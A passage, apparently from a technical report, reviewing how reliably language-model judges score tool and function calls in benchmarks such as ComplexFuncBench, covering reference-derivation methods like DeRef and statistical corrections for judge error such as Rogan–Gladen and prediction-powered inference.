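These results are inconsistent. The annotators disputed 35 of the 480 scores. Even if every correction moved a judge from perfect agreement to complete disagreement, its alignment could fall by only 35/480, or 7.3 points. Alignment fell by more than that for four of the six judges, including a drop of 10.2 points for Gemini. Until someone finds the cause of the discrepancy, the recommendation of GPT-OSS-120B has little support.

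### Judging a single step

Two other benchmarks from 2026 test judges one step at a time. Neither shows the judge a reference. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPRMBench*, give the judge the history of a run and two possible next actions, and ask which is correct. Guessing would score 50%. They took the cases from four existing benchmarks:

| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | ToolSandbox | Berkeley leaderboard | Average |
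|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5% | 93.0% | 70.0% | 45.9% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 83.7% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 86.7% | 75.3% | 40.8% | 73.2% |

The judges did well on isolated mistakes, where a model had followed the reference path up to the step in question. The cases from ToolSandbox and the Berkeley leaderboard also include mistakes from complete runs, in which a model made its own decisions from the start. On the Berkeley cases, the three judges did no better than chance, and possibly worse. With 111 test cases, each score has a margin of error of about nine points.

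The difference between a correct and an incorrect action can be subtle. In one printed Berkeley case, the user wants some files copied into a folder. One action copies them directly, using their paths. The other first changes to the directory where the files are, which is correct because this version of the copy function works only in the current directory. A judge could easily miss that rule in the function's description.

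The labels may also be at fault. Li and colleagues used a language model to find the first mistake in each failed run and propose a correction. They kept the case if GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku all voted that the correction was better. GPT-5 and Claude approved most of the Berkeley cases but then chose the wrong action in more than half of them, which is hard to explain if the labels are right.

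The voters may have agreed more readily because they knew which action was supposed to be correct, or many of the Berkeley cases may have had split votes. People checked only some of the split votes, but they agreed with the labels in 96 of 100 verified cases from the whole benchmark.

Li and colleagues also trained their own judge from Qwen3-4B, and it scored 86.4% on the Berkeley cases. This shows that there is a pattern to learn. But because the training cases came from the same process as the Berkeley cases, the score doesn't show whether the pattern is good function calling or a quirk of the labels.

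In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two human experts labeled each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. A neutral step might be a reasonable search that finds nothing. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the model corrects itself. The experts agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767.

The original labelers could see official solutions and suggestions from three language models, which may have influenced their labels. A separate group relabeled 100 runs without the models' suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign of little bias, but that level of agreement would also fit a modest amount.

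The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, labeled 81.6% of the steps correctly. It identified the first mistake in a run, or correctly found none, 65.8% of the time. Reasoning usually helped here, unlike in AgentJudgeBench. For example, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.1% to 63.2%. But GPT-5.2's chat version beat its reasoning version.

Judges were also less accurate on longer runs. On the longest quarter of runs, their accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower at labeling steps and 11 to 22 points lower at finding the first mistake. Having a judge read a whole run is therefore a poor way to find where a long task went wrong. ComplexEval's judge has an easier job because it compares calls as they happen, but the conversation it has to read still grows with every step.

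The strongest judges tended to label too many steps as correct, even though the prompt asked them to be strict and didn't default to full marks. About 77% of the steps in the Berkeley leaderboard runs were correct, so a judge that approved every step would have scored about the same. Only three of the 20 judges did better, and the best reached 81.8%.

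## Correct values that judges reject, and wrong ones they accept

A judge's mistakes also depend on where an argument's value came from. If the user typed "Perth Airport", the judge can find those words in the request. But a vehicle's identifier may appear only once, far down a search result that the judge sees only in shortened form. Ma and colleagues, who ran the car-rental test, sorted correct values by origin and measured which ones judges tended to reject. Their judges, which had no human-written reference call, tended to accept values stated in their input and reject values that weren't, so they accepted some wrong values and rejected some correct ones.

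### Five routes to a correct value

A program assigns each value to the first of these routes that fits:

| Route | Where the value comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | the part of the conversation that the judge receives | "Perth Airport", which the user typed |
| Cut history | a part of the conversation that the judge doesn't receive | vehicle 657356933 in the car-rental test |
| Reformatted | text in the history, after a change of format | 2024-12-15 from "15 December 2024" |
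| Default | the function's schema | `image_quality="high"`, when the user asked only for a picture of a man in a red dress |
| No source | nothing that matches, so the model has to work it out | 17:00 from "5 in the afternoon" |

The program looks for matching text, so it can label a value "no source" even when the value follows obviously from the request. It assigns routes to wrong values in the same way. The benchmark's reference call determines whether a value is correct.

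The judge scores one value at a time, from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be correct. For ComplexFuncBench, its input is the user's request, the last three steps and the first 1,000 characters of each result. In the car-rental task, the user wants to pick up a car at Perth Airport and return it at Brisbane Airport. After two location lookups and a car search, the model's next call uses vehicle number 657356933, which was in the part of the results cut from the judge's input. Two judges, CLM and Jev, scored the number 0.40 and 0.41, and Qwen3-8B scored it 0.00. These low scores are understandable, since nothing in the input distinguished the number from an invented one.

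### The derivation gap

Ma and colleagues define the derivation gap of a route *p* as

$$\text{gap}(p) = A_\tau(\text{visible}) - A_\tau(p)$$

where *A* is the share of correct values that the judge accepts and τ is the score above which it accepts a value. They set τ separately for each judge and benchmark, so that the judge accepts 80% of all correct values. A single threshold would be unfair because judges use the scale differently. On ComplexFuncBench, Qwen3-8B reaches 80% at a score of 0.002 and CLM at 0.631.

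For example, on one benchmark CLM accepted 84.36% of the correct visible values and 52.43% of the correct defaults, a gap of 31.93 points. The gap shows which correct values a judge is more likely to reject, but not how many it would reject in practice, because the threshold fixes the overall share of correct values rejected at 20%.

The test used three sets of calls:

- **FC-RewardBench**, from *ToolRM* (2025), pairs correct calls with mistakes that real models made. Ma and colleagues kept 630 single-turn requests in which the mistake was a wrong value. The judge could see each request and schema in full.
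- **ComplexFuncBench** supplied 347 correct calls, and the AgentSuite runs supplied 644 wrong ones.
- **FinTrace**, from *FinTrace* (2026), has 800 expert-annotated examples of financial tasks. It supplied 2,334 correct calls, and code made a wrong version of each by changing one argument, for example by moving a date by one to three years.

CLM and Jev are scoring models that return only a probability. The other five judges are open language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. "Out of view" in the table combines every route except "visible", and all figures are percentage points.

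| Judge | ComplexFuncBench, out of view | ComplexFuncBench, cut history | FinTrace, out of view | FC-RewardBench, defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 30.8 | 66.6 | 26.0 | 31.9 |
| Jev | 22.7 | 59.4 | 27.8 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.7 | 76.8 | 23.3 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 74.9 | 24.0 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.0 | 57.1 | 29.8 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.0 | 56.0 | 23.3 | 49.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.1 | 80.5 | 30.7 | 50.5 |

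On ComplexFuncBench and FinTrace, the out-of-view gap ranges from 22.67 to 36.13 points. Most of the ComplexFuncBench gap comes from cutting the search results. The published counts imply that, for every judge, cut-history values account for at least about two-thirds of that gap, although they make up at most 38% of the correct out-of-view values.

Cutting can't explain the gap of 14.40 to 50.51 points for defaults on FC-RewardBench, because the schema in the judge's input states each default. The defaults were correct about as often as visible values (77% and 75%), so their accuracy doesn't justify the gap. On the rest of FC-RewardBench, the gap is much smaller, at 0.6 to 12.3 points with all the out-of-view routes combined.

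FinTrace is weaker evidence because there was good reason to doubt its no-source values. Only 45% of them were correct, compared with 97.5% of the visible ones. The same applies to ComplexFuncBench, where 462 of 1,209 no-source values (38%) were correct.

A call fails if the judge rejects even one of its arguments. Ma and colleagues examined correct ComplexFuncBench calls with some arguments in view and others out of view. The lowest-scoring argument was out of view in 70% to 95% of these calls, depending on the judge, compared with 49% expected by chance. Letting Qwen3.8-27B reason before answering didn't narrow its out-of-view gap on the benchmark, which was 29.0 points with reasoning and 26.0 without.

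### Hiding the source of a value

To test whether judges follow whatever value they can see, Ma and colleagues took one value out of each of 257 FC-RewardBench requests and put it in the result of an earlier call, in a list with seven wrong entries. The new request identified the right entry by an attribute that no other entry had. In one version of the list, the right entry came second, where the judge could see it, and in the other it came last, after the cut, where it could not. The first entry was wrong and visible in both versions.

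AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a random correct value above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. The four judges in this test had AUROCs between 91.89% and 99.88% when the right entry was visible, and between 39.80% and 49.03% when it was hidden.

In this test, the judges usually scored the visible wrong entry above the correct value, with an AUROC of 27% to 40%. They did slightly better than guessing against wrong values that appeared nowhere in the text, where the published figures imply an AUROC of 58% to 70%. The judges could therefore partly recognize a suitable value, but whether a value appeared in the text affected their scores more. The visible entry's attribute didn't match the request, so they could have rejected it without seeing the correct one.

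Three of the judges can read long inputs, and giving them the whole list restored their AUROC to between 98.39% and 99.86%. Full histories also helped on the original ComplexFuncBench tasks:

| Judge | Cut-history gap, shortened input | Cut-history gap, full history |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 59.4 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.9 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.1 | 3.4 |

With full histories, AUROC on no-source values fell by 13.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for Jev, and hardly changed for Qwen3.8-27B. The histories contained no text matching these values, and the extra material may have interfered with the weaker judges' scoring.

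Defaults need a different fix because the judge's input already includes them in the schema. Restating the default on a separate line, along with any related words from the request, changed acceptance by at most 6.18 points. Adding an explanation that the default applied in this case worked much better. In one example, a user asks about all of Adriel's internships without naming an organization, so the organization should keep its default, "Not specified". Qwen3.8-27B scored that value 0.18 both with the original input and with the default restated, but 0.99 with the explanation. This example is extreme, and it is the only one of 142 in which all four judges followed the same pattern.

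### Having another model write the reference

These results suggest giving the judge a statement of what each value should be. In DeRef (short for "derived reference"), a separate model, the deriver, reads the full history and the schema. It writes up to three sentences stating what the argument's value should be and where it comes from, or that the context doesn't determine it. The deriver doesn't see the value under test, so it can't simply justify that value. The judge then reads this note along with its usual shortened input.

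For the rental car, the note raised the scores to 0.75 for CLM, 0.68 for Jev and 1.00 for Qwen3-8B.

The next table gives AUROC on all ComplexFuncBench values. RevisEval, an earlier method, rewrites the model's own call and gives the judge the rewritten version as a reference.

| Judge | Shortened input | Full history | RevisEval | DeRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 63.4% | not tested | 81.8% | 85.6% |
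| Jev | 75.0% | 79.8% | 87.2% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 66.9% | 81.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.9% | 85.5% | 93.5% | 95.1% |

DeRef also improved all four judges on the other two benchmarks. On FC-RewardBench, where the judges' input was already complete, the gain was 17.1 points for CLM but only 1.4 for Qwen3.8-27B. The note therefore seems to help a strong judge mainly when its input is incomplete.

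RevisEval kept the wrong value in 17.0% of the wrong ComplexFuncBench arguments. DeRef largely avoids this by hiding the value from its deriver, which named the wrong value in 1.1% of them. But hiding the value did not help on every benchmark. When Ma and colleagues let the deriver see it, average AUROC rose by 2.7 points on ComplexFuncBench but fell by 2.6 on FC-RewardBench and 0.8 on FinTrace.

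They also removed parts of the method one at a time, with Qwen3.8-27B as the judge on ComplexFuncBench:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 95.1% |
| Deriver reads only the judge's shortened input | 85.5% |
| Deriver doesn't reason before writing | 88.2% |
| Smaller deriver (Qwen3-8B) | 88.6% |
| Judge sees only the expected value, without the explanation | 90.9% |

The full history matters most. The explanation helps mainly when the deriver doesn't settle on one value. Removing the explanation in those cases lowered AUROC from 82.8% to 60.4%. When the note did state a value, removing the rest of the note lowered AUROC by only 1.4 points.

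Qwen3.8-27B can instead judge each value directly by reasoning over the full history. This reached 90.3%, below DeRef, and took 11.2 seconds per value. Writing one reference took 7.3 seconds, and the judge can reuse it for every model that reaches the same point in the task.

With DeRef's notes, the gap for cut-history values on ComplexFuncBench was still 26 to 38 points, larger than with the full history. But DeRef's AUROC on those values was higher, because AUROC also reflects how well the judge rejects wrong values. A builder who mainly wants to avoid rejecting correct identifiers would do better to start by giving the judge the uncut search result.

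### When the reference is wrong

A judge that relies on the reference will also follow a bad one. Ma and colleagues started with notes that named the correct value, replaced it with a wrong value for the same argument, and left the other words unchanged. On ComplexFuncBench and FC-RewardBench, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. AUROC fell from at least 92% to between 43% and 78%.

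In one FC-RewardBench task, the user wants an alarm at 5 in the afternoon. A model had set it for 15:00 instead of 17:00. The table shows how two of the judges scored each time:

| Judge and value | No reference | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 17:00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, 15:00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 17:00 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 15:00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

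The wrong note still quoted the user's words, "5 in the afternoon", so the judges could have detected the contradiction. This is again one of the clearest cases. Only 14 of 749 arguments made all four judges reverse both verdicts.

Judges can also accept a wrong value without an explicit reference to support it. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the cut history and added the surrounding text to the judge's input. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of them, although the text showed only that each value existed. Qwen3.8-27B, the larger judge, accepted two, so it was much less likely to accept a value just because it was present, even though it followed the false notes.

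### How far to trust these results

Each argument has only one accepted value in the data, so DeRef gets credit when its note makes a judge reject a different value that is also correct. Annotators who checked the values did not confirm 3% of the "wrong" labels in ComplexFuncBench and 4% in FinTrace. To allow for this, Ma and colleagues deleted the same share of all wrong values, picking those whose removal would hurt DeRef most. The gains were still at least 11.8 points on ComplexFuncBench and 0.9 on FinTrace, so label errors can't explain the main result. Nobody independently checked the FC-RewardBench labels.

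The choice of judges is a bigger limitation. The largest open model had 27 billion parameters, and the study included no general-purpose frontier model. The main experiments also used only one deriver. Frontier judges may be better at recognizing that a default applies, but they still couldn't recover an identifier from text they weren't given.

### Missing and wrong references in question answering

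Studies of judges that grade answers to questions have tested stronger models. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write 160 questions with answers, and added 40 corrected math and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Experts then graded 1,200 answers from six models. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, as Cohen's kappa, when it judged one answer at a time:

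| Reference GPT-4o received | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

A reference has to add something that the judge doesn't already have. The expert's answer helped most when GPT-4o couldn't answer the question itself. GPT-4o's own answer didn't help in those cases because it repeated the same mistake. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that having judges write their own references from the shortened input raised AUROC by at most 3 points.

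A person doesn't have to write the reference, though. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 when given an expert's reference and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answer, which people had checked. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from another question, so an irrelevant reference did no measurable harm. AgentJudgeBench's judges also mostly ignored references from other tasks. But when people edited the right reference to make it wrong, kappa fell to 0.21. Subtle errors like these are also the ones a benchmark's builder is most likely to miss. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 had written for the older benchmark were wrong or inconsistent.

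Without a reference, judges of ordinary questions tend to give wrong answers too much credit, as Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found in tests covering three languages (*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*). Adding a reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human labels. The error with the rental car was the opposite, probably because nothing about the number 657356933 makes it look right, whereas a wrong answer in fluent prose can look plausible.

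Judges also sometimes ignore a reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 judges to grade against them. For example, they changed the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The answer "Bing Russell" should then pass, because the judge's task is to compare the answer with the reference. But judges often marked such answers wrong, citing their own knowledge.

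The share of verdicts that followed the instructions on science questions shows two kinds of failure. The false references here were answers to other questions:

| Judge | Passes an answer that matches the false reference | Fails a true answer that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 24.0% |

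GPT-4o and the ordinary Qwen model usually rejected answers that matched the reference. The reasoning versions accepted nearly all matching answers, but the smaller one also accepted three-quarters of the true answers that contradicted the reference. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it follow the false science references less closely, but telling it to use only the reference reduced the average loss of accuracy from 48.7 to 34.1 points.

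Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't remove the problem. That is true of many of the models they tested, but GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset, so the best judges of 2025 had nearly solved it.

Ma and colleagues' judges followed false references much more readily than GPT-4o did here. The kind of value probably explains much of the difference. Lee and colleagues found that most judges resisted a false reference less when its answer was plausible, when it named an obscure person, or when the fact changed quickly. In the first two benchmarks of Ma and colleagues' swap test, the wrong values were real models' mistakes, and such mistakes are usually plausible. A judge also has no prior knowledge of a particular vehicle number or tomorrow's hotel price to compare with the reference.

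### What carries over to ComplexEval

The rental-car mistake should rarely happen in ComplexEval, because the reference call contains the correct identifier. If the pair reaches the judge at all, the judge compares two identical numbers, which is the easiest kind of comparison. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* notes that part of the benefit of a reference in question answering is similarly mechanical, since a correct answer repeats the reference.

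Defaults are harder to judge when the reference call omits them, because the judge has no value to compare. ComplexEval's criterion about defaults helps more than only restating the default, but GPT-4o still has to recognize that the criterion applies. This is another reason to fill in defaults with code.

The sizes of the gaps don't carry over to ComplexEval's judge, which is a different model and compares whole calls. Ma and colleagues' judges scored single arguments without a human-written reference, and most of the ComplexFuncBench gap came from shortening the results. The tendency to follow a reference is more relevant, because a wrong reference can make the judge reject a correct call, as with the hotel dates in the Melbourne task. A judge that ignored the reference in order to accept that call might also accept real mistakes elsewhere.

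GPT-4o's own knowledge is most likely to interfere when it judges the names of well-known places. The effect may be smaller than in Lee and colleagues' tests, since ComplexEval's prompt doesn't label either call as correct. A builder can check this without human labels by taking saved pairs of calls that name the same city in different ways, such as "New York" and "NY", and changing both to another city, such as "Los Angeles" and "LA". The calls still match each other, but neither now fits the user's request. If the judge starts rejecting them, it is grading the calls against the request instead of comparing them.

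## Working out what judge errors do to the score

A judge that wrongly rejects only 2% of correct calls can still lower a success rate noticeably, because one rejected call is enough to fail a task. Suppose a task needs *k* calls, a share *r* of correct calls reaches the judge, and the judge wrongly rejects a share *f* of those. If the errors are independent and the model can't retry, then

$$\text{share of perfect runs that fail} = 1 - (1 - rf)^k$$

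If the judge checks every call, a 2% false-rejection rate fails 9.6% of perfect five-call runs. But ComplexEval uses its judge only for calls that the other two tests don't accept. If 20% of correct calls reach the judge, and its sensitivity is 97.8%, as in the earlier worked example, it wrongly fails about 2.2% of perfect five-call runs, or 4.4% of perfect ten-call runs. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many calls reach their judge, so readers can't do this calculation for the published scores.

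If retries repair half of the false rejections, the loss on five-call runs falls from 2.2% to 1.1%.

Retries also affect false acceptances. With the worked example's specificity of 70%, the judge accepts a run with two wrong calls only 9% of the time, because it has to accept both. But if the model retries a wrong call with a different wrong call, the judge has a 51% chance of accepting at least one of them.

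The invented results below combine both kinds of error for 1,000 runs of five calls each, without retries. Each flawed run has one wrong call, which reaches the judge.

| Runs | Number | Scored as successes |
|---|---|---|
| All five calls correct | 700 | 685 |
| One wrong call | 300 | 88 |
| Total | 1,000 | 773 |

The reported success rate is 77.3% and the true rate is 70%. If half of the false rejections get repaired and every rejected wrong call leads to one more wrong attempt, the reported rate rises to about 84%.

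### Correcting the share of accepted calls

If the builder knows how often the judge errs, some algebra can remove the average effect. Let θ be the true share of correct calls among those the judge saw. The judge accepts most of the correct calls and some of the wrong ones:

$$\text{observed share} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \theta) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for θ gives

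$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the judge accepts 80% of the calls, with a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 70%, the true share of correct calls is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.978 + 0.70 − 1), or about 74%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models.

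Correcting for this judge's errors lowers the score when the true share of correct calls is below about 93% and raises it when the share is higher. Above that point, wrong calls are so rare that the judge rejects more correct calls than it accepts wrong ones.

The formula applies only to calls the judge scored. Suppose 4,000 of 5,000 calls pass by exact match or identical response, and the judge accepts 800 of the other 1,000. The uncorrected call accuracy is 96%. Applying the formula to the judge's 1,000 calls gives 738 correct, which brings the total to 4,738, or 94.8%. Applying it to the overall 96% would give 97.4%, raising the score when the correction should lower it.

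A success rate is harder to correct because the saved run can't show what the model would have done if the judge hadn't wrongly rejected a call. The builder can have people judge whole runs and correct the rate using the judge's sensitivity and specificity on runs, but would need to continue some of the affected runs from where the judge made its mistake.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The corrected 74% looks as precise as the original 80%, but it isn't, because the judge's error rates are also estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the approximate variance:

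$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here *p* is the observed share among *n* judged calls, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the sensitivity and specificity. People labeled *m*₁ correct calls and *m*₀ wrong calls. When the judge is only slightly better than guessing, the denominator is small, so the corrected score is very unstable.

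The worked example had 360 correct calls and 40 wrong ones. With 1,000 judged calls, the standard error of the corrected score is about 3.5 points, and about two-thirds of the variance comes from having only 40 wrong calls. With Lee, Zeng and colleagues' small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval is about 66% to 79%. The usual interval around the uncorrected score is 77.5% to 82.5%, which doesn't include the corrected estimate.

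In simulations with a judge sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70%, 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, the method's 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

Labeling more wrong calls, so that the sample has roughly equal numbers of correct and wrong ones as their allocation rule recommends for this example, would lower the standard error to about 2.5 points with the same 400 labels. If the extra labels come mostly from calls the judge rejected, the analysis has to weight them.

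Sometimes the builder would do better without the judge. If people labeled 400 of this model's own calls, the share they accepted would have a standard error of only 2.2 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that human labels alone gave a more precise score than using any of the judges. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, the judge GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to be worth using.

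### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses human labels to measure the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists eight later papers that apply such ideas to AI evaluation.

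Suppose a model has 1,000 judged calls and people label a random 200 of them. The judge accepts 80% of the 800 unlabeled calls. Among the labeled ones, the judge accepts 78% and people accept 72%, so the judge is too generous by 6 points. The estimate is

$$80\% - (78\% - 72\%) = 74\%$$

The human labels alone would give an estimate of 72%. The judge's verdicts raise it because they suggest that the labeled sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of wrong calls than the rest.

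A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the verdicts count:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{unlabeled}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labeled}})$$

Here *Ȳ* is the share that people accept, and each *p̂* is the share that the judge accepts. The judge's verdicts have no effect when λ = 0, and setting λ = 1 gives the 74% above. The best λ for a judge like this one is about 0.66, which gives 73.3%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples, provided the labeled calls are a random sample of the calls being scored.

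Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{labeled}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{labeled}}}{N}\right)}$$

*N* is the total number of calls and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the example ρ² is about 0.56, so 200 labels and 800 further verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 360 labels would alone. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model being compared. The judge should have a ρ² of at least 0.4, and below 0.2 it isn't worth using.

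The correction can still be necessary when the judge agrees closely with humans. In one of Arawjo's simulations with pass-or-fail scores, Cohen's kappa between judge and humans was 0.81, which usually counts as almost perfect. Tests on the uncorrected verdicts still found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

Prediction-powered inference can go wrong if the labels come from an older or better model. In the 400 pairs from the worked example, people accepted 90% and the judge accepted 91%, so the judge's rate was one point too high. If the judge accepts 80% of a new model's calls, subtracting that point gives 79%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 74% because it accounts for the new model making more wrong calls. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but it works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for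 both models.

### When error rates differ between models

Suppose two models both have 74% of their judged calls correct. The judge has the same sensitivity for both, but its specificity is 70% for model A and 50% for model B, perhaps because B makes more mistakes with plausible place names. The judge then accepts 80% of A's calls and 85% of B's. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 74% and 81.5%, which widens B's false lead from 5 points to nearly 8.

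Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the estimated difference, in points, with two judges:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
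| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The correction with shared error rates made the wrong result worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero. PPI++ put the right model ahead but exaggerated the lead. Both judges were poor at recognizing Gemma's wrong answers. Youden's *J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a judge that guesses gets 0. The two judges got 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

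The judge in the worked example has a *J* of 0.68, so errors this large may never occur on a function-calling benchmark. But on the math questions, where the judges did better and their error rates didn't clearly differ between the models, the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 or 8.9 points when the models were actually within 0.3 points of each other. Ranking close competitors therefore requires labels for each model.

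### A lead of half a point

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by five of ComplexFuncBench's 1,000 tasks. If the only question is which model did better on these particular tasks, the uncertainty comes from the judge's errors. The judge would have put the wrong model first if it had failed six more of GPT-4o's correct runs than of Claude's.

Most readers want to know which model is better at this kind of task in general, and for that the choice of tasks also matters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set. The standard error of a success rate *s* on *n* independent tasks is

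$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

The standard error of GPT-4o's score is about 1.5 points if the 1,000 tasks are treated as independent. But the tasks are ten versions each of 100 originals. If all ten versions of a task always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 100 independent results, and the standard error would be 4.9 points.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. In Miller's analysis of MGSM, a benchmark of 250 math problems, each in ten languages, accounting for the repeated problems raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, a factor of 1.88. The middle row of the table applies the same factor to ComplexFuncBench.

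| How similar the ten versions are | Standard error of GPT-4o's score | Standard error of Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |
| As similar as in MGSM | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Always the same result | 4.9 points | 6.9 points |

The last column treats the two models' results as unrelated. Both models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task should give a smaller standard error, but the published category results limit how much smaller. GPT-4o completed 59 more tasks than Claude across hotels, flights and attractions, while Claude completed 64 more across car rental and the cross-domain tasks, so at least 123 tasks were completed by only one model. Even if the tasks were independent, the standard error of the lead would be at least 1.1 points, more than twice the lead.

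Anyone with the saved runs can estimate the uncertainty directly by resampling. Each round draws 100 original tasks at random, allowing repeats, keeps all ten versions of each task drawn, and calculates the difference between the models. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions rather than individual wordings. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's methods to more than two models.

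This interval still leaves out uncertainty from the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in tests on safety and political ideology. Running more tasks doesn't solve this, because every task uses the same judge and prompt.

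### Two scores for GPT-4o

LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, ranks GPT-4o first on ComplexFuncBench at 66.5%, six points above the 60.5% that Zhong and colleagues reported. In June 2026 the site listed seven results, all reported by the models' developers and none verified.

The 66.5% comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, published in April 2025. It is for the 20 November 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Zhong and colleagues tested the 6 August version. OpenAI doesn't say which judge it used or describe its setup for this benchmark. The expired travel dates could also have affected the response test, if OpenAI used it. How much of the six points came from the newer model can't be determined from the published information.

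The same announcement shows how much the choice of judge can change a score. OpenAI writes that GPT-4o, the default judge for the conversation benchmark MultiChallenge, "frequently mis-scores model responses", and it published a second set of scores judged by o3-mini. GPT-4o's score rose from 27.8% to 39.9% with the new judge. GPT-4.5 led o3-mini by 3.9 points when GPT-4o was the judge, but trailed it by 0.1 points when o3-mini was the judge.

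Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 61.0% comes from the original test, where the older GPT-4o scored slightly lower, so the two sources together don't show that GPT-4o leads Claude by 5.5 points. Explaining the six-point difference between the two GPT-4o scores would require running both versions with the same judge and settings, several times each.

OpenAI has also reported 66.5% for a different model, the voice model gpt-realtime, on an audio version of ComplexFuncBench.

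### What to disclose

The checklist below combines recommendations from Arawjo and Fiedler with details that matter for function calls.

1. **Models and settings.** Give the exact versions of the tested model and the judge, the judge's full prompt, the output limit and the rules for retries.
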